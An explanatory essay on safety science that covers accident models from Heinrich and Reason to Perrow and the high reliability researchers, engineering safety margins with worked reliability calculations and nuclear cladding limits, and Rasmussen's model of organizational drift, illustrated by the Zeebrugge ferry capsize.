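# Safety Margins and Drift Toward Limits in Complex Socio-Technical Systems

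## Complex socio-technical systems and how they fail

Safety science is the study of how accidents happen in hazardous industries and how organizations can prevent them. One of its best-known claims is that organizations running dangerous technology tend to use up their safety margins in small steps, each of which looks sensible to the people who take it. A safety margin is the distance between where a system operates and the point at which it fails or people lose control of it. Researchers call the gradual movement toward that point drift. The claim came out of a longer argument about why large accidents happen, a question that engineers, psychologists and sociologists have answered quite differently.

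### The basic terms

In a hypothetical chemical plant, two liquids react and give off heat. Pipes carry some of that heat back to warm the incoming raw material, which saves fuel. If the reactor overheats, pressure rises and the vessel can burst and release a toxic gas. Operators watch the reactor from a control room, a contractor maintains the pumps, head office sets production targets, and a government inspector visits once a year.

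A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organizations, rules and regulators that design, run and control it. The definition is this broad because organizations and politics can contribute to failures. *Explaining technology failure* (2008), an essay on two nuclear disasters, traces part of the destruction in both to how the plants were organized and to the politics around them.

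A hazard is the event or condition that people are trying to avoid, here the overheated reactor and the escape of gas. A complicated process does not by itself create a hazard. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a bakery may run a complicated process and still be very safe, because it has no toxin or large store of energy to release. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that causes at least a specified level of loss, and adds that the event need not be unexpected. For example, the plant's managers may know that a valve will stick one day.

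Such a reactor needs more than one safeguard, so the plant has a cooling system, a temperature alarm, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve that vents excess pressure to a scrubber. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. This protection depends on the safeguards being independent. If the cooling pump, the alarm and the shutdown all draw on one power supply, a single electrical fault disables all three.

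The recycled heat gives the plant two further properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. If a fault chills the incoming raw material, the reaction slows, less heat comes back to warm the next batch, and the operators see a temperature falling for no obvious reason. The second is tight coupling, which means that parts depend on one another so closely, with so little slack, that an event in one quickly affects others. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain period once it has started. A storage tank between the heating pipes and the reactor would loosen the coupling, since operators could run from the tank while they worked out what was wrong, but it would also cost money and waste heat.

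### Chains of errors and layers of defence

In the 1930s the American safety writer Herbert Heinrich described an accident as a row of five falling dominoes: a person's social environment and ancestry, the person's own fault, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that every domino but the first mainly locates the cause in the individual. Removing one domino keeps the rest standing, so in this model accidents are preventable, mostly by selecting and training better workers. If an operator opens the wrong valve and the escaping gas hurts someone, an investigator using this model can blame the operator's carelessness and has little reason to ask why two valves with opposite effects had identical handles.

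In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, the slips and violations of people at the controls, from latent failures, which managers and designers create. Chris Ansell writes in *Disaster Incubation* that latent failures are more worrying because they often persist undetected. Reason's account of how the two combine became known as the Swiss cheese model. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) describes it as a series of barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. Each barrier has holes that open and close at random, and harm occurs when the holes line up. The diagram spread widely. In 2000, the safety researcher Ronald Westrum told a US advisory committee about a conference at which six speakers in a row had shown it.

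On this model, prevention is possible but never complete. An organization can add barriers and close holes, and the odds improve quickly if the barriers are independent. Suppose each of the plant's four safeguards is out of action on one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons. All four will then be out together on one day in a hundred million. If head office cuts the maintenance budget and each safeguard is now out on one day in ten, all four will be out together on one day in ten thousand, or about once in 27 years. Each safeguard is out only ten times as often, but the plant has become ten thousand times more dangerous. The weakness of the cheese image is therefore its assumption that holes open at random. They often open for a shared reason, and the image does not explain what that reason might be.

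### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner had looked for such causes some years before Reason. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared the public inquiries into three British disasters and found common features, including rigid institutional beliefs and a habit of neglecting complaints from outside. In his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, he argued that large disasters need time, resources and organization, and that "a concatenation of random events" is most unlikely to produce one. Bills, Costello and Cattani (2023) reprint the passage in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective of his work.

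Turner divided the course of a disaster into six stages. At the start, people hold accepted beliefs about the hazards they face and take precautions to match. During the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices or understands them. A precipitating event then exposes the gap between belief and reality. The onset of the disaster follows at once, then rescue and salvage, and finally a readjustment in which inquiries and new rules bring beliefs back into line with what happened.

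Later writers took up the incubation stage, which Turner thought goes unnoticed for several reasons. One is the decoy, a visible problem that draws attention away from a larger one. At the chemical plant, a faulty sensor sets off the temperature alarm several times a week, and the maintenance crew keeps working on the sensor while a cooling line slowly clogs. Neighbours complain of a smell, but the company dismisses them as ignorant of chemistry. The rule on how much solvent may be stored in the yard dates from when the plant was half the size, and nobody follows it. Information about these problems is scattered among people who do not talk to one another, and those who suspect the worst are reluctant to believe it. Turner thought that by this point the nature of the last error hardly matters, because some operator will eventually make one.

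If the warnings exist beforehand, people can in principle act on them, so Bills and colleagues read Turner as holding that major disasters are foreseeable and preventable. But Turner also wrote that our ability to prevent disaster is limited and that even successful strategies depend partly on luck. In *Man-made disasters*, Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000) extended Turner's model to events such as Chernobyl and Bhopal. They looked for the causes in the interaction between technology and organizational failings.

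The evidence has a weakness, because Turner worked from inquiries, which cover only systems that failed. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an explosion blame them without checking the plants that had both and never exploded. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made this objection to accident investigations in general, and it applies directly to incubation. A clogged line and an ignored neighbour look like warnings once the reactor has burst, but Turner's method gives no estimate of how many plants run for decades with both.

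### Normal accidents and high reliability

Perrow's theory, set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001), an encyclopedia entry, summarizes it. Anything in a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings, so designers add backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that no designer or trainer anticipated, which defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures cascade. Perrow called the result a system accident or a normal accident, using "normal" to mean inescapable for that kind of system, even if very rare.

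Three Mile Island fitted the pattern closely. The accident combined four failures, any of which the operators could easily have handled alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The instrument readings were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the high-pressure injection of water, as they had been trained to do, and this made the accident worse. More than half the core melted. According to Perrow, the rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

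Perrow charted industries by complexity and coupling. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand why it fails, though they may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one. Most manufacturing is simple and loosely coupled. Perrow concluded that no amount of effort will rule out a system accident in nuclear and chemical plants, which are both complex and tightly coupled. He argued that if such an accident could kill hundreds, society should abandon the technology, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

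Perrow's theory of system accidents explains fewer accidents than its fame suggests. He attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to large, avoidable mistakes, and he thought accidents caused by ordinary component failures were vastly more common than system accidents. He considered these ordinary accidents preventable and believed they persist partly because production pressure multiplies small failures. By contrast, his purest case of a system accident requires no production pressure, and nobody in it does anything seriously wrong.

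At about the same time, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that had not failed. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began the work in the mid-1980s, and Karl Weick soon joined them, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They observed ordinary working days in air traffic control, electricity grids and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* credits this kind of fieldwork with reviving research on high-risk organizations. Roberts proposed calling an organization a high reliability organization if it could have failed catastrophically on tens of thousands of occasions but did not.

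The group found that these organizations share several habits. Staff treat small errors as signs of larger problems, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most decide, regardless of rank. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. The researchers concluded that organizations with these habits can avoid system accidents, and they disagree with Perrow on this point.

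The Berkeley researchers and Perrow disagree about backups and authority. The Berkeley researchers saw duplicated equipment and checks as a source of safety. On an aircraft carrier, for example, at least three people share control over the setting of the arresting gear. Perrow, and later the political scientist Scott Sagan, argued that each backup adds complexity and may encourage people to take more risk. Perrow also argued that tight coupling requires fast central command, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the trouble, and that an organization can hardly have both. The Berkeley group replied that carriers do have both, because authority follows rank during routine operations and moves to the front line in a crisis.

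Safety records have not settled the debate between normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Sagan collected many near misses in the handling of American nuclear weapons, which readers can take as evidence of either luck or sound defences. Leveson and colleagues argue that both sides defined their terms too loosely for any safety record to decide between them. On their analysis, air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with wide spacing between aircraft and sectors that barely interact, so its record is not evidence that good habits make a tightly coupled system safe. The aircraft carriers that researchers studied were operating in peacetime, so captains could cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence, whereas few chemical companies can stop production so freely.

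Perrow's chart is also flawed. It places aircraft in its most dangerous corner, though they have a remarkably low accident rate, and ranks mining fairly low, though it has always been dangerous. (Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as dangerous manufacturing that the chart misplaces, but this is unfair because Perrow put them near nuclear plants.) Perrow himself conceded that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, in which case the chart would partly assume what it was meant to explain. His narrower point survives these objections. A spare pump protects the chemical plant against a random pump failure, but not against a design in which the heating loop spreads problems from one end to the other.

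Both sides also assumed that an accident begins with something failing. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every part worked as specified. Its legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The software, as specified, interpreted the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Leveson and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system and can't be established by checking parts one at a time.

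The lander, though, was never safe, because its flaw was in the original design. Organizations that run the same plant for thirty years pose a different problem. Turner's idea that disasters incubate for years comes closest to addressing it, but the safety researcher Sidney Dekker complains, in Ansell's summary, that Turner and Reason both still focused too much on finding the broken component. Leveson and colleagues, borrowing from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, describe systems that migrate over time toward a state in which a small deviation can cause a catastrophe.

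The chemical plant could easily become unsafe even though every pump runs and nobody breaks a rule. Head office raises output by two per cent a year, doubles the interval between valve tests because no valve has ever failed one, and drops the second operator from the night shift. After ten years, one clogged pipe, which the plant would once have tolerated, can cause a release. Turner, Perrow and the Berkeley researchers left open how a safe system becomes unsafe while nothing in it breaks.

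## What a safety margin is and why it varies

Ten years of small changes at the hypothetical chemical plant, such as dropping an operator from the night shift, used up some of its safety margin, but we can't tell how much if we define a margin as a distance. Engineers have a more exact definition, which works well for pumps and pressure vessels but much less well for a night shift.

### Capacity, load and uncertainty

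A component's load is the demand it faces, and its capacity is the largest demand it can meet. Its safety margin is capacity minus load. If a plant's cooling system can remove 150 kilowatts of heat and the reaction gives off 100, the margin is 50 kilowatts.

A safety factor is capacity divided by load, which in this case is 1.5. A much smaller cooling system that removes up to 15 kilowatts from a 10-kilowatt reaction has the same factor, but 6 extra kilowatts would overwhelm it. People use these terms loosely, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) defines a margin as either a difference or a ratio. A factor also means little unless the designers intended the part to bear that load. The physicist Richard Feynman raised this objection to a safety factor that NASA had claimed on the space shuttle.

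In practice both capacity and load vary. River water warms in summer, pipes foul, and some batches of raw material react more strongly than others. Suppose that capacity still averages 150 kilowatts, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, and that load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and vary independently. The margin on any given day then follows a normal distribution too. Its mean is 50, and its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, is the sum of the other two variances. The cooling fails when the margin drops below zero, so the useful number is how many standard deviations the mean lies above zero. Engineers call this number β:

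β = (mean capacity − mean load) / √(variance of capacity + variance of load)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Here β is 50 divided by the square root of 325, or about 2.8, so the cooling falls short on about 0.3% of days, roughly once a year. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Case | Capacity (spread) | Load (spread) | Safety factor | β | Chance of failure |
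|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 150 (15) | 100 (10) | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| Both spreads double | 150 (30) | 100 (20) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 8% |
| Load rises | 150 (15) | 120 (10) | 1.25 | 1.7 | 5% |
| Capacity falls | 130 (15) | 100 (10) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 5% |

When both spreads double, failures become about thirty times as common, but the average margin and the safety factor do not change, so a manager who watches only the averages would miss the increase.

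The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) uses the same formula under the name "margin to damage" and applies it to the emergency pumps of a nuclear plant. After a pipe break, these pumps draw water through screens that debris can clog, and they may fail if the pressure at their inlets drops too low. The margin is the spare pressure, which engineers express as a height of water. In a worked example with generic figures and an enlarged screen, the average margin was 12.8 feet, but most results were spread up to about 15 feet above or below that, so the pumps ran short of pressure in almost one simulated case in five. The agency adds that an analyst who used average temperatures and reported a margin of 0.4 feet would in effect be reporting a 50% chance of failure.

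Part of such a spread comes from real variation, such as changes in the river's temperature. The rest comes from ignorance about things that do not vary, such as how badly a particular pipe has fouled. The agency wants analysts to keep the two separate. If the 8% in the table comes from variation, the cooling will fall short about one day in twelve. If it comes from ignorance, the cooling may be adequate every day or inadequate every day, and the 8% reflects the engineers' uncertainty about which, which they could reduce by inspecting the pipe.

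Redundancy means having a second component that can do the same job. It mainly protects against breakdowns, whereas a margin protects against high load or low capacity. Suppose an identical second cooling system takes over whenever the first falls short. If the two fell short independently, both would do so on about one day in 130,000. But both must cool the same reaction, so even if their capacities vary independently, both fall short on about one day in 13,000.

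### Regulatory limits and failure points

To use the formula, engineers must know how much a component can bear. For many nuclear components they do not, because finding out would require repeatedly testing fuel or containment buildings to destruction, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls prohibitively expensive. Regulators instead set a limit that they are confident is below the point of failure, and operators must show that their plants would stay within it.

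A well-known limit of this kind applies to cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold a reactor's uranium fuel. If a pipe breaks and cooling water escapes, the cladding heats up, reacts with steam and can turn brittle. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* limits the cladding's calculated peak temperature to 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). The calculated temperature comes from a computer model of a hypothetical accident.

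There are therefore two gaps, one between the calculated temperature and 2,200 °F, and another between 2,200 °F and the temperature at which the fuel is damaged. Nuclear specialists use "safety margin" for both. The IAEA uses the term for the first gap, and notes that a plant with zero margin in this sense has not necessarily reached the point of failure. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says the industry commonly uses it for the second gap, so that a plant just under 2,200 °F still has an adequate margin. The agency acknowledges that experts in the same discussion can use the term in different senses without noticing. For organizations, the counterpart of 2,200 °F is the accepted limit, the line people treat as safe enough. The counterpart of the damage temperature is the accident boundary, beyond which accidents occur.

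The size of the second gap is open to dispute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes one of the dangers in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature* (2021). The reaction between cladding and steam gives off heat. Once the reaction produces heat faster than the surroundings can remove it, the cladding gets hotter and the reaction speeds up, causing a runaway rise in temperature. The NRC had earlier concluded that the 2,200 °F limit leaves a conservative margin before this happens, although the limit was not intended for that purpose. In 2009 a petitioner, Mark Leyse, argued that experiments on bundles of fuel rods had produced runaway reactions below 2,200 °F. The NRC rejected the petition in 2021, saying Leyse had not presented enough new information or argument to justify a change.

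The NRC has revised its view of how cladding fails. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), it proposed new criteria because researchers had found further ways in which cladding becomes brittle. McCree (2016), the NRC's executive director for operations, sent the commissioners a draft final rule in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria*. As of July 2026, the regulation still contained the 2,200 °F limit and listed no amendment after 2007. Research can thus change the estimated distance between the limit and failure even when the limit and the reactors stay the same.

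### How operators spend a margin

When regulators wrote the cladding rule in the 1970s, engineers understood reactor accidents poorly, so regulators required pessimistic assumptions at almost every step. The resulting margin was probably large, but the models were too crude to measure it. Two decades of research produced more realistic models, which were meant to show how far plants were from the limits. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, engineers rarely used them that way. Electricity markets were being opened to competition, and operators wanted more output from existing plants. The new models often showed that a plant could produce more power and still meet the criteria. Some in the industry said the models had "liberated" margin, which operators then used.

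In a hypothetical example, a pessimistic model predicts a peak fuel temperature of 2,100 °F in a reactor accident. A realistic model of the same plant predicts 1,800 °F, including an allowance for its own uncertainty. The operator switches to the realistic model and raises the reactor's power until that model also predicts 2,100 °F. The calculated margin to the 2,200 °F limit is 100 °F both before and after the change, but an accident would now heat the fuel more.

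The IAEA considers this kind of exchange legitimate, and the β formula partly supports this. If engineers at the chemical plant cut the spread of capacity from 15 to 9 and the spread of load from 10 to 6, they can let the average load rise from 100 to 120 while β stays at 2.8 and the calculated chance of failure stays the same. But the average distance between load and capacity falls from 50 kilowatts to 30, and this distance also protects the plant against problems that the model leaves out. The OECD agency gives the same reason for setting limits well short of damage, which is to allow for "unknown unknowns", and better knowledge of the river and the pipes does not reduce these.

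Small steps can also go unmeasured. A nuclear plant has many margins, in degrees, pressures and thicknesses of oxide, and analysts can't simply add them up. The OECD agency's method converts them all into probabilities. For each possible accident, analysts estimate the chance that a variable such as temperature will exceed its limit, multiply this by the accident's expected frequency, and add the results. They can then use the total to compare a change that affects temperature with one that affects pressure. But if an increase in power raises the predicted peak temperature from 800 °C to 850 °C, the total does not move, because the chance of exceeding the 1,204 °C limit is negligible in both cases. The agency acknowledges that some experts would call this an erosion of margin. Eight such increases would bring the predicted peak to 1,200 °C, and the total would change very little until the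 last few.

The agency also warns that several changes together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. As a partial safeguard against accumulation, the Code of Federal Regulations requires operators to keep a running total of the temperature effects of changes to their accident models and of errors found in them, and to report to the NRC within 30 days if the total passes 50 °F. Operators add the sizes of the effects regardless of direction, so corrections that lower the calculated temperature cannot cancel out those that raise it. For example, a correction of 30 °F upward and another of 25 °F downward count as 55 °F. The rule does not require a similar total for changes to the plant itself.

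In July 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing some of its requirements. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators propose alternatives to existing acceptance criteria. They could also change some calculation methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for testing their models. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism", as Power Magazine reported. Some conservatism becomes unnecessary when research removes the uncertainty it covered. It is harder to judge how much conservatism a plant needs for unknown unknowns, because no calculation can show the amount.

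### When the load is work and the capacity is people

Writers on safety also apply the word "margin" to organizations, where the load is the work that arrives and the capacity is the staff's ability to deal with it. Resilience researchers treat margin as one property of a resilient system, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to build a safety margin into their decisions about risk.

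The margin for routine work can still be calculated. If the chemical plant's maintenance crew has 400 hours available in a month and the inspections due will take 320, the margin is 80 hours and the safety factor is 1.25. With a few years of records showing how much both figures vary, a manager could calculate β for the crew much as an engineer does for a pump.

An emergency in the control room is much harder to express in numbers. The number of alarms is a poor measure of the load, because forty alarms from one failed pump may call for a single decision, while two contradictory readings may occupy everyone on shift. The crew's capacity depends on training, sleep, and whether the person who understands the heating loop is at work. These share no unit with alarms, so nobody can subtract one from the other. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with degrees and pressures, but they can convert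 both to probabilities because they have a limit for each variable and a tested model of how the plant behaves. Analysts can estimate how often operators make mistakes at a defined task, but the emergencies in Perrow's theory are ones nobody defined beforehand.

A second difficulty is that workload and capacity affect each other, whereas the β formula treats them as independent. Suppose a crew can handle 150 tasks a day on average and receives 100, with the same spreads as the cooling system. If busy days tire people and slow them down, so that the correlation between load and capacity is −0.5 (on a scale from −1 to 1), the chance of falling behind rises from 0.3% to about 1.1%. If people instead work faster on busy days and the correlation is +0.5, the chance drops below 0.01%, less than a hundredth of the tired crew's, even though the averages and spreads are the same. The same crew may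 work faster during a hard week and more slowly the week after.

Unlike an overloaded beam, which bends or breaks, an overloaded crew usually drops some of its work. If the maintenance crew is 30 hours short, it may postpone the valve tests, and the plant keeps running. The crew's load has exceeded its capacity with no visible result, but the plant may now have a stuck valve that nobody knows about. The organization has covered its shortage of hours by using up some of the physical margin. An investigator who looked only at whether the month's work got done could easily miss this.

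The idea of a margin is still useful despite these difficulties. Nuclear engineers have often used "margin" without a number. According to the OECD agency, they extended the term after Three Mile Island to mean the distance from a feared event such as a core melt, without defining how to measure it. The IAEA advises calculating at least whether a margin will grow or shrink before deciding on a proposed change to a plant. People can often tell this much about an organization. Removing the second night operator reduces capacity and gives the remaining operator more to do, so the margin shrinks, whatever its size. For other changes, even the direction is unclear. A new checklist may catch errors but also takes up time during an emergency.

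An organizational margin is a real quantity for countable, repeated work. For an organization as a whole, the margin can at best be described as larger or smaller, so a claim that a company has lost half its safety margin has no definite meaning. A claim that a particular decision reduced the margin can still be true and checkable, even when nobody knows how large the margin was originally.

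## Rasmussen's model of migration toward the boundary

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen thought that an organization's safety margin tends to shrink, and for much the same reasons in shipping, chemicals and nuclear power. It may be possible to identify this tendency even when nobody can say how large the margin is. Rasmussen spent decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, where the group's research began with control and safety systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led the group to consider operators, the managers who set their working conditions, and finally regulators and the law. Local safety improvements often achieved less than the researchers expected, because people adapted to them in ways nobody had predicted. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) proposed a model of how that adaptation works and where it leads.

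### Three boundaries and two gradients

Rasmussen's model works like a map on which each point represents a possible way of running the hypothetical chemical plant. Rasmussen names three boundaries around the space in which the plant can run. Beyond the boundary to economic failure, the plant costs so much to run that the company fails. Beyond the boundary to unacceptable workload, the work is more than the staff can do or will put up with. Beyond the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, which is the accident boundary, people lose control of the reaction. The plant's current position on the map is its operating point.

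Two steady pressures, or gradients, act on the plant's operating point. Managers press for lower costs, which pushes the operating point away from economic failure. Workers look for easier ways to do the same job, which pushes it away from excessive workload. Together, the two gradients tend to carry it to the accident boundary unless somebody creates a comparable pressure away from that boundary.

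The operating point also varies as people adapt their work to circumstances, such as a pump out of service, a late delivery or a new colleague who needs help. Rasmussen compares these small variations to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. People also discover through these variations that a job can be done faster or at lower cost.

A gradient can have a large effect and still escape notice. Suppose that a plant's way of working shifts each week by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and that pressure to reduce cost and effort adds an average of 0.1 unit toward the accident boundary. This steady push is a tenth of the size of ordinary weekly variation, so no supervisor could detect it in any one week. But the push accumulates in proportion to time, whereas the random shifts partly cancel and their spread grows only with the square root of time. After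 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, the push has moved the plant 40 units toward the boundary, while the random shifts add up to a total with a standard deviation of only 20.

Rasmussen's model is a diagram with a supporting argument, and it has no numbers or units. He defended this abstraction by analogy with thermodynamics, in which a physicist can describe a gas by its boundaries and the forces on it without tracking individual molecules. He likewise wanted safety researchers to study boundaries and gradients instead of cataloguing individual errors.

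### The argument for migration

Rasmussen starts by observing that work leaves people with choices, which he calls degrees of freedom. Even a detailed instruction does not settle every question of timing and method, and its writer usually had one task in mind, while the person following it has several under way. Rasmussen says that people never follow rules to the letter in practice, and that civil servants can strike by doing so. Even nuclear operators modify their instructions, often rationally given their workload and the time available. An investigator can therefore almost always find a broken rule after an accident, but this explains little if people were regularly breaking the same rule beforehand.

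Rasmussen next assumes that people make these choices by searching for methods that cost less or take less effort. He includes the risk of failure among the things they weigh, along with the pleasure of exploring. But they get feedback on savings sooner than on risk. A worker who skips a step saves ten minutes today, and a manager who cuts a post sees the saving in this year's accounts, but the added risk of an accident may not become apparent for a decade.

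Defence in depth weakens the feedback people get when a safety measure fails. If the chemical plant's relief valve sticks because the crew has stopped testing it, the plant runs as before, since the cooling system and the automatic shutdown still work. The failure also changes what is safe for everyone else, so an operator who runs the reactor slightly hot is relying on a valve that somebody in another department has neglected. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to degenerate systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. Unlike the Swiss cheese model, this explains why holes would open in several layers at once, because the people who maintain the layers are all under the same pressure.

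Rasmussen infers from these premises that practice will very likely migrate toward the accident boundary until an ordinary variation in someone's work carries the system across it. Investigators then call that act the root cause. In Rasmussen's view, preventing it would probably have done little more than delay the accident, because a different act would have set it off later.

The model's weakest premise is that pressures to reduce cost and effort push work toward danger, which they do not always do. A company that repairs its pumps promptly may lose less production and also have fewer accidents. The two gradients can also oppose each other, since a second night operator costs money but lightens the work. Migration occurs only where the cheaper or easier option is also less safe and nobody resists it strongly enough. Rasmussen thought this combination was common in the 1990s because technology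 was changing faster than management, and much faster than regulation, while competition kept managers' attention on short-term finances.

### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. It capsized four minutes after passing the outer harbour wall, and 193 people died, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. Rasmussen used the accident as the main illustration of his 1997 model. Rasmussen and Svedung later examined the official inquiry's findings in detail in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (2000).

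The crewman who was supposed to close the doors was asleep in his quarters and did not hear the call to stations. The bosun, the last person to leave the car deck, saw nobody at the doors but did not close them, because that had never been part of the job. A general instruction required the officer in charge of loading to make sure the doors were secure. Officers had come to read this as a duty to check that someone was at the controls, and they usually went up to the bridge before the doors had closed so that the ship could leave at once. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Company orders required captains to assume the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did. The ship accelerated quickly to 18 knots, and its bow wave flooded the car deck.

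Rasmussen's interest was in the decisions that had prepared the way, which people in separate departments had taken at different times:

- **Route.** The company had the ferry built for the crossing between Dover and Calais, where both ports could load its two car decks at once. Zeebrugge could load only one deck at a time, and at high tide its ramp did not reach the upper one. Crews therefore pumped water into the forward tanks to lower the bow.
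- **Equipment.** The forward tanks had no connection to the high-capacity pumps, and a chief engineer complained that pumping took about half of the normal crossing time. On the day of the accident the ship left with its bow about 0.8 metres lower than its stern.
- **Cargo.** Freight vehicles carried on average about 13% excess load, and modifications had made the ship itself about 250 tons heavier than the builders' estimate.
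- **Staffing.** Because the Zeebrugge crossing was longer and gave officers more rest, the company assigned two deck officers under the captain instead of three. Regulations allowed this, but nobody reorganized the duties to match.
- **Timetable.** Managers pressed crews to leave Zeebrugge early. One memo told them that "sailing late out of Zeebrügge isn't on". On the day of the accident the ship was five minutes late.

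Most of these choices were sensible within the department that made them. Together they left the ship low at the bow and departing in a hurry, with too few officers to carry out the duties assigned on paper. The inquiry did not regard the overloading as a cause of the capsize, but Rasmussen and Svedung include it as a sign of the same tendency to work up to a boundary.

The case supports Rasmussen's point about hidden losses particularly well. The company's ships had already put to sea with bow or stern doors open at least five times without serious harm. Managers knew about some of these sailings but did not warn the other captains. The officers' increasingly narrow interpretation of the loading instruction is also a clear example of migration, since their practice changed although the wording did not.

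Other parts fit less well. Rasmussen argues that decision makers in separate departments could hardly see the whole picture, but several captains had seen important parts of it and had written to management. One asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. Commenting on the request, a manager asked whether captains needed an indicator to tell them that the storekeeper was "awake and sober". The company's managers had therefore read a description of the danger and still turned down a cheap remedy. Much of the evidence also describes how the company worked in 1987 without showing that it had once worked better. For example, the standing orders never mentioned closing the doors, and that gap may have existed from the start, like the flaw in the Mars Polar Lander's software.

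Rasmussen also attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl and the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in Britain to systematic migration. Perrow attributed the first two to large, avoidable mistakes. Both accounts can be true if commercial pressure led people to make those mistakes, though an accident report alone is seldom enough to establish that.

### How the accepted limit moves

Only an accident shows for certain where the accident boundary lies, so people need another guide in daily work. In *Going solid*, which applied the model to hospitals, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) added the accepted limit, which they call the marginal boundary. Anyone who crosses it deliberately breaks a social norm, and people who realize they have crossed it unintentionally hurry back. Many of the episodes that organizations call near misses are unintentional crossings of this kind.

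Staying well inside the limit takes money and effort, so organizations tend to work close to it and sometimes cross it on purpose to see what happens. Cook and Rasmussen call this "flirting with the margin". Because the accepted limit lies short of the accident boundary, crossing it usually doesn't cause an accident. People conclude that the limit was too cautious, and it gradually moves outward. A painful, well-publicized accident moves it back inward in one step, but it drifts outward again during the long quiet period that follows.

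In a hypothetical example, the accident boundary is at 100 and the accepted limit starts at 80. Each excursion goes 4 units beyond the current limit, and each one that ends without an accident raises the limit by 2.

| Excursion | Accepted limit beforehand | Point reached | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80 | 84 | 16 |
| 5th | 88 | 92 | 8 |
| 9th | 96 | 100 | 0 |
| 10th | 98 | 102 | Past the boundary |

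The tenth excursion causes the accident, although it goes no further past the accepted limit of its time than the first did. The accepted limit is then 98, so nobody ever decided that operating beyond 100 was acceptable. It was reasonable to learn from experience. The first excursion was good evidence that 84 was safe, at least in that day's conditions, but people mistakenly treated it as equally good evidence about 86.

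The size of the excursions matters as much as the creep. Suppose the plant goes 12 units beyond the limit on a bad day instead of 4. At the start, this would take it to 92, which is harmless. By the sixth excursion, the limit has reached 90, so an excursion of the same size would take the plant to 102.

Cook and Rasmussen sort systems by where they operate and how much they move. Stable low-risk systems stay far from the accident boundary and move in small steps. Stable high-risk systems work near the accepted limit and depend on keeping their movements small. Unstable systems make large, sudden shifts that can take them from low risk to high risk. Cook and Rasmussen place high reliability organizations, such as those the Berkeley group studied, near the limit. They attribute these organizations' safety to a limit that hardly moves and an accurate, shared idea of where they stand. The same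 reasoning applies to β, the number of standard deviations between average operation and failure. A system that runs 10 units short of the boundary with a standard deviation of 2 is five standard deviations away from an accident. One that runs 30 units short with a standard deviation of 15 is only two away, so it is much more dangerous.

### Going solid

A stable system can become unstable quite suddenly. Cook and Rasmussen call this "going solid", a slang term from nuclear plants. A steam boiler is manageable while it holds both steam and water, because steam compresses and absorbs changes in pressure. The boiler "goes solid" when it fills completely with water, and small disturbances then cause abrupt changes that are hard to control. Empty beds give a hospital a roughly similar buffer.

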